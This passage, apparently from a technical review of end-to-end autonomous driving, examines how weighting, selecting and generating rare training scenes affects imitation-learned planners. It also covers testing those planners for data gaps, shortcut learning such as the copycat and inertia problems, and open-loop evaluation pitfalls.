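The team compared training with and without this rule. With it, the training loss fell to 20 after roughly half as many iterations, although each epoch used only half the images. They measured the loss on the original mix of data, so the faster drop didn't come from an easier test. Computing time would fall by less than the number of iterations, because the encoder has to process the whole dataset again in every epoch. The network also trains on more than half of the data overall, since each epoch draws a new subset.

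This result shows faster training, but not better driving in rare situations. Amini and colleagues didn't report the error on rare scenes separately, so the improvement could have come mostly from common ones. They didn't test the resampled controller in closed loop either. Their data also left out turns and lane changes, so the rule had no examples of those manoeuvres to boost. (Members of the team later applied the idea to face detection, which the section on bias covers.)

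### Rare actions and important moments

A simpler approach is to weight each frame by how rare the driver's action is. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues did this in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They estimated the density ĝ(a) of each combination of steering and acceleration in their training data and weighted each frame by 1/ĝ(a). They trained on eight routes in one CARLA town. The rarest action was the short burst of acceleration after a light turned green.

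In a second town that was new to the controller, weighting raised the closed-loop driving score from 34 to 98 out of 100 and cut the number of red lights it ran from about 3 per kilometre to none. The task was simple, however. The streets had no other traffic, and instead of camera images the controller received a map-like view from above that marked the route and the state of the lights. In such a setting, rare actions are nearly all responses to traffic lights or bends, so rarity is a good guide to importance.

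Weighting by rarity can fail on busier roads. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) studied a model that chooses its target speed from eight classes. The standard version gave common classes less weight, from 0.29 for a target speed of zero up to 4.76 for 16 metres per second. When they removed these weights, the closed-loop driving score rose from 82 to 85, averaged over three training runs. They suggest that the problem was the low weight on the zero-speed class, which was the most common because it included long waits at red lights, but also included stops for pedestrians.

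Zimmerlin and colleagues then selected frames by change instead, keeping every frame in which the target speed or the direction of the path had changed noticeably since the previous frame, plus a random 14% of the rest. This halved the dataset. They trained for twice as many epochs to keep the number of training updates similar, and the model scored 5.6 on a very difficult closed-loop benchmark, compared with 5.2 for the model trained on all the data. The difference is small, but it suggests that many of the discarded frames were redundant.

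### Moments when the action changes

Frames in which the driver's action changes matter especially for controllers that see several past images. A driver's action usually changes little from one moment to the next, so such a controller can get a low training error by inferring the previous action from those images and repeating it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, call this the copycat problem. At a red light, a controller with this problem matches the recording in every frame except the one in which the driver sets off. When it drives by itself, it stays stopped because it keeps repeating its last action.

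Suppose the action changes unpredictably in 1% of frames, and a copycat has an error of 1 in those frames and 0 everywhere else. Its average error is 0.01. A controller that responds properly to the road might have an error of 0.03 in every frame, so training would favour the copycat. If the 1% of frames had five times the normal weight, the copycat's weighted average error would be 0.05/1.04, or about 0.048. The controller's would still be 0.03, so training would favour the controller.

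To find these frames, Wen and colleagues train a small network ψ that predicts each action a_t from earlier actions alone, without any images. Its squared error is the action prediction error:

APE_t = ( ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t )²

In the driving tests, the 10% of frames with the highest error got a weight of 5 and the rest got 1, so the top tenth made up about 36% of the total weight. The method needs no labels, and the small network is quick to train.

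The table shows the percentage of test drives completed in CARLA's dense traffic, averaged over three training runs. In one version of the test, the controller also received the car's current speed. Without the speed, past images mattered much more.

| Training method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 43 | 9 |
| Past images, no weighting | 33 | 26 |
| Past images, keyframe weighting | 43 | 37 |
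| Past images, weighting by action frequency | 20 | 15 |
| Past images, weighting by the controller's own errors | 3 | 10 |
| Past images, DAgger | 35 | 28 |

Keyframe weighting did better than DAgger, even though DAgger could ask an expert for 120,000 extra labels. When the controller was given the car's speed, keyframe weighting only brought it back to the level of a controller that saw a single image, although with fewer collisions. Weighting by action frequency again made driving worse.

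On recorded validation drives with the speed given, keyframe weighting reduced the error in the important, high-weight frames by 22% but increased it in the other frames by 27%. The average open-loop error rose by 10% even though the controller completed more drives, so choosing between the two controllers by that average would have selected the worse one.

The weights can also be too large. Success barely changed between weights of 4 and 6, but with a very high weight the controller sometimes couldn't even follow its lane. Wen and colleagues warn that the method could give extra weight to wrongly recorded actions, because they look unpredictable. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) later found that keyframe weighting only partly reduced copying.

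*Beyond Planning* (2026) still uses this idea. It describes a driving controller trained with extra weight on stopping and setting off, the start of emergency braking, and sharp steering.

### Frames that the planner gets wrong

Training can also give more weight to frames that the model handles badly. In tests by Wen and colleagues, this failed badly when the weights came from the controller's own imitation errors and grew over repeated rounds of training. A milder version has worked better. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each plan for safety, progress and comfort after every epoch. A scene gets double weight in the next epoch if the model's plan scores more than one point out of 100 below the human driver's. The program then rescales all the weights to average 1.

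On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates plans in recorded traffic, this weighting raised the planner's score from 85.9 to 86.5. The two models had the same data, starting point and random seed, so the comparison isolates the effect of weighting fairly well. But it is only one pair of training runs, and the 0.6-point gain could depend partly on the seed. Other road users in NAVSIM also follow their recorded movements no matter how the car drives.

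### Braking and setting off at traffic lights

*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested weighting on a current type of model, a vision-language-action model trained on real driving. The model receives half a second of front-camera images, the car's recent motion and the route, and predicts the next five seconds of driving. In the team's data, about 1.5% of frames involved hard braking and about 2.8% setting off from rest.

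The weights come from the path that the human driver went on to take, so they need no extra labels. A program calculates the car's speed and acceleration at each tenth of a second and checks for two groups of events. A frame counts as braking if any of these is true:

- The car slows by more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- It slows by more than 3 m/s² at any single step.
- It is moving at the start and loses more than 30% of its speed.

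A frame counts as accelerating if the car sets off from rest with sustained acceleration, accelerates at more than 2.5 m/s² at any step, or speeds up by more than 2 m/s. Each event has a fixed weight, which is larger for rarer events. If several braking events apply to a frame, the program uses the largest weight, and it does the same for acceleration. It then multiplies the braking weight by the acceleration weight and caps the result at 15.

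Simply multiplying the losses by these weights would increase the total loss, which would act like a higher learning rate. The program therefore divides each weight by the average weight in the batch:

w̄ᵢ = wᵢ / mean(w)

The full formula leaves out padded time steps. In a batch of 100 frames where two have a weight of 15 and the rest have a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.28. After rescaling, the two frames have a weight of about 11.7 and the others 0.78, so the two rare frames make up 23% of the total weight instead of 2%. The paper states that no frame counts for less than it would without weighting, but this is true only before rescaling.

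The second part of the method is extra supervision about traffic rules. The team added three reserved tokens to the model's input. After the language model had processed the whole scene, small networks used these tokens to predict whether a traffic light applied to the car, the light's colour, and the position and angle of the nearest stop line. An existing perception system provided the correct answers for training these networks. The team switched the weighting and the supervision on and off separately, which gave four versions of the model.

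The first table shows how far, in metres, the planned paths were from the driven ones over three seconds. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point only.

| Version | ADE at lights | FDE at lights | ADE elsewhere | FDE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.274 | 0.964 | 0.268 | 0.956 |
| Weighting only | 0.264 | 0.945 | 0.259 | 0.938 |
| Supervision only | 0.255 | 0.932 | 0.252 | 0.906 |
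| Both | 0.247 | 0.897 | 0.241 | 0.876 |

Weighting lowered the ADE at traffic lights by 0.010 metres when added to the plain model and by 0.008 metres when added to the supervised one. Supervision lowered it by 0.019 metres when added to the plain model and by 0.017 metres when added to the weighted one. Weighting therefore accounts for about a third of the combined improvement in ADE.

The second table covers traffic rules. In a red-light overshoot, the planned path crosses the stop line, but the human driver stayed behind it. In a false stop, the planned speed falls below 1 m/s at a green light, but the human drove on. The last column shows the error in the car's speed at the stop line.

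| Version | Red-light overshoot | False stop at green | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 |
| Weighting only | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Supervision only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 |
| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 |

The complete method lowered overshoot from 7.3% to 6.8% and raised false stops from 3.2% to 3.9%. But supervision alone also lowered overshoot to 6.8%, so these results are no evidence that weighting helps a car stop at red lights. Supervision alone also raised false stops, and adding weighting reduced them by only 0.1 percentage points. Weighting most clearly improved the speed at the stop line, where it accounted for more than half of the total improvement. The effect of weighting alone on any of the three measures is unknown.

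The change in overshoot may also be too small to trust. About 11,400 validation frames had a nearby stop line. Even if all of them had counted in this test and been independent, a difference of 0.5 percentage points would be only about 1.5 standard errors. All versions were tested on the same frames, which makes the comparison more precise, but neighbouring frames from one drive are far from independent. Sudhakar and colleagues don't give confidence intervals.

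The team also divided the frames by type of driving, but only for the plain and complete models. Over five seconds, the complete model's ADE was 10% lower than the plain model's overall, about 12% to 13% lower when the driver was about to slow down, and only 6% lower when the driver was about to accelerate at a traffic light. If weighting were the main cause of the improvement, ADE should have fallen much more on the frames with extra weight than on the rest.

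The complete model trained on 75% of the sequences had lower errors than the plain model trained on all of them, except that it made more false stops at green lights. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of weighting from that of supervision. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether a car driven by the model would stop more safely or get stuck at green lights.

### Whether the weights keep their effect

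Weights may also lose their effect if training runs long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Networks trained with different class weights then agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

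This can happen when a network is large enough to classify every training image correctly. For a correctly classified image with weight w, the usual classification loss is roughly

w × e^(−m)

where the margin m measures how strongly the network favours the right class. A weight of 256 has the same effect on this loss as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters while the margins are around 5 but hardly at all once they reach several hundred. Larger margins always lower the loss a little more, so long training keeps increasing them. In simple linear models, the boundary between the classes ends up depending only on where the training examples lie, not on how much each one counts.

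Removing images from the training set did have a lasting effect in these experiments. This result may not apply to the resampling rule of Amini and colleagues, which also drops images but draws a new subset in every epoch, so most of the dropped images can return later. Over a long training run, their rule may behave more like weighting than like permanent removal.

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect partly survived with L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters and so stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which doesn't penalise large parameters, didn't preserve it. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, did help, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. But the effect of a weight then depends on other settings, so an engineer who gives braking frames a weight of 15 can't tell from that number alone how much the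 finished controller will change.

Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. One of the language models that Byrd and Lipton tested normally trains for three or four epochs, but the influence of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Ma and colleagues trained their weighted planner for only five epochs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained mathematically why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), later findings suggest that weights still matter when training is limited in length, because they affect the margins and the balance between the training data and the target data.

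Most driving models predict numbers instead of classes, so the argument about growing margins doesn't apply to them directly. But a similar problem arises if a network reproduces every recorded action exactly, because each squared error is then zero and multiplying it by a weight of 15 changes nothing. Driving models don't seem to get that close in practice. In the CARLA experiments of Wen and colleagues, errors remained even on the training data, and weighting reduced them on the important frames while increasing them on the ordinary ones.

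Some of these errors remain because drivers act differently in scenes that look the same. Suppose 5% of drivers in such a scene stop and 95% continue at 10 m/s. With squared error, the best prediction is the average speed, 9.5 m/s. If each stopping frame gets 15 times the weight of the others, the stopping frames make up 44% of the total weight and the best prediction falls to 5.6 m/s, a speed that no driver chose. With absolute error, the best prediction stays at 10 m/s until the stopping frames exceed half of the total weight, then drops to zero.

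Weights based on the recorded action can make a car too cautious in ambiguous scenes. Latent-variable weights don't have this problem because they depend only on the image, so frames that look the same get the same weight, whatever the driver did next.

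## Choosing and generating rare scenes for training

Driving fleets record far more than anyone can label or train on, so engineers have to leave most of it out. Leaving a scene out amounts to giving it a weight of zero:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), with each wᵢ either 0 or 1 and Σᵢ wᵢ = B

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on scene i, and B is the budget, the number of scenes to train on. Leaving scenes out may also have a more lasting effect than weighting them, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Spending the budget on scenes unfamiliar to the current model may work, depending on how one measures unfamiliarity, but one obvious measure has done worse than picking scenes at random.

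### Uncertainty and coverage

*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two common approaches. Uncertainty-based selection takes the scenes where the model's prediction is least certain. Coreset selection tries to cover the whole pool, so that no scene is far from a selected one in latent space. A simple coreset method is farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the scene

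arg max over i of [ min over j in S of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ ]

where S is the set selected so far and z is a scene's list of features. Suppose the only selected scene has the value 0 on a single feature, and the pool has scenes at 5, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2. Ranking the pool once by distance and taking the top two would give 9.2 and 9.1, which are nearly the same scene. Farthest-point sampling takes 9.2 and then 5, because 9.1 is now only 0.1 from a selected scene.

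### MOSAIC

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which estimates how much training on each group of scenes would raise a planner's Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), the current standard score on NAVSIM. EPDMS is a weighted average of five measures, such as progress and comfort, multiplied by four measures of compliance: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A zero on any of these four makes the whole score zero.

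The main experiment started with a planner trained on 1,000 random ten-second clips from OpenScene, a large collection of real driving, and a pool of 31,539 more. MOSAIC groups the pool by city: Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Within each city, it ranks the clips by the planner's own EPDMS on them. (The paper's description of the method has the highest-scoring clips going first, but its ablation study has the lowest-scoring ones going first, which makes more sense if the aim is to fix weaknesses.)

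The next step is a set of short pilot runs. The team continued training the planner for five epochs with 200 extra clips from one city, then with 400, and fitted a curve to the gains:

ΔU(n) = a (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the city can contribute, and τ sets how quickly the gains level off. If 200 clips bring 3 points and 400 bring 4.5, then a is 6 and τ is about 289. Two measurements are just enough to fix two parameters, so small errors can change the estimates a lot. If the second gain were 5 points instead of 4.5, a would rise from 6 to 9.

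MOSAIC then selects clips one at a time until it reaches the budget, always from the city whose curve predicts the largest gain. In the example, the first clip would add about 0.021 points. A city with a = 12 and τ = 2,000 has a larger total possible gain, but its first clip would add only 0.006, so MOSAIC takes about 360 clips from the first city before taking any from the second. In the real experiment, it drew first on Boston and Singapore, then mostly on Pittsburgh from about 500 clips until that city's clips ran out at around 3,700.

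The table shows the planner's EPDMS after training with the added clips. Without them, the planner scored 72.0. Chameleon is an earlier method that weights the cities by comparing their average features.

| Selection method | 250 clips | 2,000 clips | 8,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Uncertainty | 70.8 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| Coreset | 76.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| Chameleon | 73.0 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
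| MOSAIC | 77.4 | 82.8 | 85.0 |

With about 1,600 clips, MOSAIC matched the results of training on 8,000 random ones. Its lead over the coreset was much smaller, at 0.5 points with 8,000 clips, where the results average only two training runs. The team estimates that MOSAIC reached the coreset's best score with 16% less computing, even counting its pilot runs.

A larger practical drawback is that ranking clips by EPDMS requires labels, such as the positions of other road users, for the whole pool. Dimlioglu and colleagues looked for signals that are easier to obtain, including the planner's imitation loss, but none gave a similar ranking. A coreset needs no such labels, so a team with unlabelled recordings might accept the half-point difference.

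MOSAIC also assumes that the gains from different cities add up. In a second experiment with Navtrain, a smaller set of recordings already filtered for difficult driving, the curves predicted a score of 90.6 for 800 clips, but the planner scored 89.1. This 1.5-point error is larger than the maximum of one point that the paper gives for this kind of error.

### Why uncertainty did worse than chance

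Choosing clips by uncertainty worked surprisingly poorly. Adding 2,000 uncertain clips made the planner worse, and adding 8,000 helped slightly less than adding 1,000 random ones.

The uncertainty score was the entropy of the planner's probabilities p over 16,384 candidate paths, averaged over the frames of a clip:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Selecting scenes by entropy mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, so the method can use up its selection budget on junctions where drivers simply make different choices. It would also miss a scene where the planner confidently drives towards an obstacle absent from its training data, because the entropy there is near zero. The study didn't test selecting scenes by disagreement within an ensemble, which worked well as an alarm in simulators.

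Entropy also depends on how many candidate paths are nearly identical. An even split between two opposite manoeuvres gives an entropy of 0.69, while an even split among 100 such paths gives 4.6, even though the choice between them hardly matters.

Redundant clips could make the selection worse. Some OpenScene recordings last 50 minutes, or 300 clips. If the planner's uncertainty is high throughout one unusual recording, that recording alone could fill a budget of 250 clips.

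The Navtrain experiment gives some evidence that entropy itself is the problem. There too, uncertainty-based selection scored below random choice at every budget, though usually by less than a point. But selecting the clips where the planner had the lowest EPDMS, without grouping them, beat random choice by a wide margin, so the planner's low scores were a much better guide to useful scenes than its uncertainty.

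### CoreDNA

*Diversity Without Labels* (Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) presents CoreDNA, a coreset method that needs neither labels nor a trained driving model. It runs each image through a general-purpose vision network and makes a histogram of each neuron's activations. It then measures how far each histogram is from the same neuron's histogram for the whole dataset. The average distance over the last layer measures how unusual the image is. A second score measures how much this unusualness varies across the network's layers.

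For driving, the team added a number that summarises the car's velocity, acceleration and heading, and in some versions another for its position on the map. Farthest-point sampling then picks frames spread out across these numbers. The table gives EPDMS on NAVSIM for a planner trained on a tenth or half of the frames.

| Basis for selection | Tenth of the data | Half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.4 | 78.9 |
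| Images | 67.0 | 78.6 |
| Images and motion | 65.4 | 80.0 |
| Images, motion and position | 67.4 | 79.8 |

Training on all the data gave a score of 80.5, and training on a random half gave only 1.6 points less, so half the data was nearly enough in large part because the dataset is redundant. CoreDNA closed about two thirds of that gap, but only when it used the car's motion. Selecting half the frames by image alone did slightly worse than selecting them at random. That may be because the image numbers measure how unusual a scene is but not in what way, so a snowy street and a tunnel can get the same numbers.

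The best version also differed between the two budgets, and the team identified it from the test scores. An engineer who had to choose in advance might gain less.

Hindel and colleagues also compared choosing diverse frames with choosing difficult ones, using street recordings in which a network had to label every pixel. With a tenth of the SemanticKITTI dataset, random frames gave a score of 51.2 out of 100, while three methods that favour hard examples gave between 40.4 and 43.6. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a method that selects one hard frame tends to select the next one as well. Taking frames at regular intervals gave 53.1, higher than any version of CoreDNA.

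### Predicted difficulty at Waymo

Difficult scenes can still be valuable if the measure of difficulty is good and some easy scenes remain in the training data. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) measured difficulty using crashes in simulation. Waymo routinely tests new planners in simulations of recorded drives, and some of the planners crash. The team compressed each ten-second recording into a latent representation and trained a small network to predict from it whether a planner would collide or nearly collide.

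They then scored over 5 million recordings, sorted them into ten equal groups by difficulty, and trained a new planner on various selections. The table shows how often it failed on 20,000 ordinary test recordings in closed-loop simulation. "Any failure" also includes leaving the road or the route.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
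| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Tenth, increasingly difficult | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Training for the planner in the last row began by sampling all ten groups equally, then shifted until each group's share of the samples was roughly proportional to its average difficulty. The hardest group then made up about 36% of the samples and the easiest about 1%. This planner had 14% fewer collisions than the one trained on all the data. The paper's abstract also reports 14% better route-following, but that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

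Training only on the hardest tenth of the data reduced collisions most in the most difficult scenes. But in easy scenes, the planner was no better than one trained on a random tenth, and it was especially poor at keeping to the road and the route. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that a planner needs to train on easy scenes too.

The difficulty score had an advantage over entropy because it was based on the results of planners' driving. It also combined results from several planners, so it was less likely to reflect the quirks of any one.

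### Adding scenes

All these methods choose from existing recordings, and finding a particular rare scene among them is hard. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people label 90 rare kinds of object and scene, such as wheelchairs and cows, in about 424,000 street images. They then tested how well current vision-language models could find these objects and scenes from a text description. The best model had a mean average precision of only 14%, where 100% would mean ranking every relevant image above every irrelevant one.

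Another option is to create rare scenes, for example in a simulator. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) generated thousands of short CARLA routes, each built around one situation, and found that closed-loop success kept rising as the training set doubled. The gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes, but the diffusion planner, which generates a path by gradually removing noise, showed no sign of levelling off.

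Real recordings of rare events often come from a dashcam, but a driving model may need views from several cameras. *OpenLongTail*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), generates the missing views. It estimates the car's path and the distance of each visible object, then projects the front camera's pixels into the other cameras' views. For a rear view, it uses earlier front images, since what was ahead a moment ago may now be behind. A video model fills in the rest, one camera at a time, using the views it has already made to keep each new one consistent with them.

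The results are far from exact copies. In new scenes, the front-left view had a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.3 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range. The views were much more consistent with each other than those generated by earlier methods.

### Real, synthetic and random additions

To test the generated views in training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpamayo-R1, the vision-language-action model described earlier. The model used four camera views, and only the left and right ones were synthetic. The front view was a real recording of a rare event, and the close-up was a crop of that recording.

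Every fine-tuned version trained on 10,000 random drives. Four of them also trained on rare scenes from NVIDIA's recordings, and some of those four added scenes from Waymo's WOD-E2E. The team tested the versions in AlpaSim, which rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and lets the model drive through them. Each cell shows the simulator's driving score (higher is better) and the collision rate.

| Training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
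|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.457, 71% | 0.534, 50% | 0.575, 50% | 0.683, 50% | 0.534, 59% |
| Random only | 0.659, 25% | 0.670, 0% | 0.733, 0% | 0.936, 0% | 0.716, 11% |
| + NVIDIA, real | 0.743, 0% | 0.688, 0% | 0.758, 0% | 0.938, 0% | 0.764, 0% |
| + NVIDIA, synthetic | 0.747, 0% | 0.662, 0% | 0.717, 0% | 0.935, 0% | 0.748, 0% |
| + NVIDIA and Waymo, real | 0.691, 13% | 0.691, 0% | 0.735, 0% | 0.958, 0% | 0.736, 6% |
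| + NVIDIA and Waymo, synthetic | 0.699, 13% | 0.689, 0% | 0.765, 0% | 0.950, 0% | 0.748, 6% |

Fine-tuning on random drives accounts for most of the improvement. It cut the average collision rate from 59% to 11% without any deliberately chosen rare scenes. A newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, also collided in 61% of runs without fine-tuning, including every run with cyclists.

Rates like 50% and 100% suggest very few runs. The paper describes 53 test events with two runs each, or 106 runs, but no whole number of collisions out of 106 rounds to the lowest non-zero average, 5.6%. One collision in 18 runs does, and the other averages also fit 18 runs: eight at complex intersections, two with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two in work zones.

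If so, the rare scenes reduced collisions from two to zero. A model with a true collision rate of 11% would get through 18 runs without a collision about 12% of the time, so this could easily be luck. The driving scores also rose, but the rare scenes weren't compared with an equal number of extra random drives. The table does suggest that synthetic side views did about as well as real ones, although 18 runs could hide a fairly large difference.

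The same caution applies to the Waymo scenes. Liu and colleagues suggest that adding these scenes worsened results at complex intersections because they rarely show the situations in the test. For instance, NVIDIA's recordings had 62 examples of a person directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. This explanation is plausible, but the increase in collisions was probably a single crash.

### Choosing among synthetic scenes

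Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, used much larger tests. Their system, AutoScale, adds synthetic scenes to 85,000 real ones, choosing those that resemble the planner's failures. It gives each pair of a test scene i and a candidate j a priority of

(1 + αᵢ) × (1 − sᵢ) × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the planner's score on the test scene, vᵢ and vⱼ are latent representations of the two scenes, and αᵢ is larger for kinds of scene where the program expects more data to help. The program then retrains the planner, tests it again and adjusts the mixture, for five rounds. These are the EPDMS results for a planner called DiffusionDrive:

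| Synthetic scenes added | Difficult test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 84.2 |
| 50,000 random | 29.5 | – |
| 50,000 chosen | 32.4 | 85.6 |
| 100,000 chosen | 33.5 | 85.9 |
| 237,000 without selection | 32.6 | 85.9 |

Choosing scenes by the planner's failures was clearly better than choosing them at random. On the ordinary test of 12,146 real scenes, training on 100,000 chosen scenes only matched training on the 237,000. The method needs fewer scenes, but its five rounds of training probably take more computing time than one run on the larger set.

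The difficult test has 244 real scenes and 4,164 scenes rendered with 3D Gaussian splatting, the same technique that produced the training scenes. Some of the gain on this test may therefore come from the planner adapting to rendered images. Comfort also got worse in the rendered scenes, with one measure falling from 72.8 to 46.1 when the planner trained on 100,000 chosen scenes.

The benefit may also depend on the planner. *CriticalScenes* (2026) fine-tuned two planners on the same kind of generated near-collisions, and the planners' closed-loop results differed substantially.

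## Testing driving models for bias

Engineers often reweight or add training data to remove bias, but "bias" has three meanings in work on driving models. The training data may contain too few examples of a situation. The model may have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings but doesn't cause it. Or the model may perform worse for some groups of people than for others. Each needs its own test, and reweighting can't correct all three.

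| Bias | How to test for it | What reweighting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Score each kind of scene separately | Can help if the data contain some examples |
| Shortcut | Change or remove an input, or let the model drive | Can help only if the shortcut fails in some recordings |
| Worse results for some people | Score each group separately | Can help if the gap comes from a lack of examples |

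The limit on shortcuts follows from the training loss. Suppose model f brakes for pedestrians and model g brakes for zebra crossings, and every pedestrian in the recordings is on a crossing, so that f and g always give the same output. Then for any weights wᵢ,

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), aᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(g(xᵢ), aᵢ)

and no choice of weights favours f. If a few recordings show pedestrians crossing elsewhere, the two losses differ, and extra weight on those frames does favour f. Keyframe weighting, described earlier, works in this way because it gives more weight to frames where copying the previous action fails.

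### Scoring each kind of scene

A slice is a part of the test data that shares some feature, such as night, curves or intersections. Suppose an engineer retrains a planner and compares its average displacement error (ADE) before and after:

| Slice | Share of frames | Old ADE (m) | New ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight road | 80% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Day, curves and intersections | 15% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
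| Night | 5% | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| All frames | 100% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The new planner lowers the overall error by about 5% but raises the error at night by a third. An engineer who looked only at the overall error in the bottom row would release the planner without noticing the increase at night.

Evaluating night and intersection slices separately can miss a problem that occurs only at intersections at night. But combining features quickly makes the slices small, since six yes-or-no features give 64 slices. With ten test drives in a slice and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

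A CARLA comparison by Zimmerlin and colleagues shows why it is useful to score slices of a benchmark separately, and why small slices are hard to interpret. Their controller, TransFuser++, completed 67% of the 220 short routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark without an infraction, compared with 33% for the best earlier model. On routes that test giving way, however, it succeeded on 40% and the earlier model on 50%. Every model's score in this slice is a multiple of 10%, so the slice probably has only ten routes, which would mean the two models differ by one route.

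The gap between the model and the rule-based program that supplied the training drives is more convincing, because that program succeeded on 90% of the same slice. The gap may be partly because TransFuser++ has no rear camera. Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that it can't recognise an emergency vehicle coming from behind, because lidar alone doesn't distinguish one from an ordinary vehicle. Giving such scenes more weight in training wouldn't add the missing camera view.

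Failure monitors need slices too, as the near-chance results on sharp bends in the audit by Advani and colleagues showed.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a shortcut in a controller that received one camera image and the car's current speed. Much as in the copycat problem described earlier, the controller learned from waits at red lights to associate zero speed with no throttle, so when it drove by itself, it sometimes stopped and never set off again. They called this the inertia problem and measured it by counting the drives in which the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

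The problem became more common with more training data. In an empty town with new streets and new weather, a controller trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its drives and ran out of time in 4%. One trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time in 42%. But in the same town with familiar weather, the 100-hour controller did slightly better, completing 72% of its drives compared with 66% for the 10-hour controller. Two controllers with identical data and settings but different random seeds also differed noticeably in how readily they stopped.

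Speed is useful to a driver, but it also made it easy for this controller to go wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed more generally that an imitating controller can do worse when it receives more information. The paper proposed finding the true causes of the expert's actions by letting the controller act or by asking the expert about selected situations.

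Codevilla and colleagues instead trained their network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed input. This raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in the empty town with new weather, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic there, and some cars still failed to set off.

Benchmarks don't always penalise a car for standing still. On CARLA's long routes, each infraction multiplies the driving score by a factor below 1, so driving further can lower the score. Zimmerlin and colleagues made TransFuser++ stop after 1.5 kilometres, and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. They recommend scoring by the rate of infractions instead of their number.

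### Good scores without a camera

Driving models can also use speed as a shortcut in open-loop tests. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues built a small planner that received the car's motion and past path but no camera or lidar data. Its average error on nuScenes was about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras.

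The past path came from a human driver and might have revealed part of the answer, so *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* repeated the test without it. The planner's only remaining inputs were speed, acceleration, heading and the navigation command. The table compares this planner with two camera-based ones, VAD and UniAD. The last column gives the rate at which planned paths hit the edge of the road.

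| Planner | Average error (m) | Hits road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| Motion and command, no camera | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| VAD, camera and motion | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| VAD, camera only | 1.25 | 3.8% |
| UniAD, camera and motion | 0.46 | 1.6% |
| UniAD, camera only | 1.03 | 1.9% |

The planner without a camera had the lowest average error of the six. But on the road-edge test, it did worse than both camera-based planners that also received motion data, presumably because the car's motion doesn't reveal where the road ends. Measuring only average error can therefore hide the shortcut.

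The same study also changed VAD's inputs directly. With blank camera images, VAD's object detection collapsed but its plans hardly got worse. With the speed input set to 100 metres per second, VAD produced absurd paths.

Closed-loop driving also exposes the shortcut. In the Bench2Drive results that Zimmerlin and colleagues list, VAD completed 15% of its routes without an infraction and UniAD completed 16%, but the planner of Zhai and colleagues completed none.

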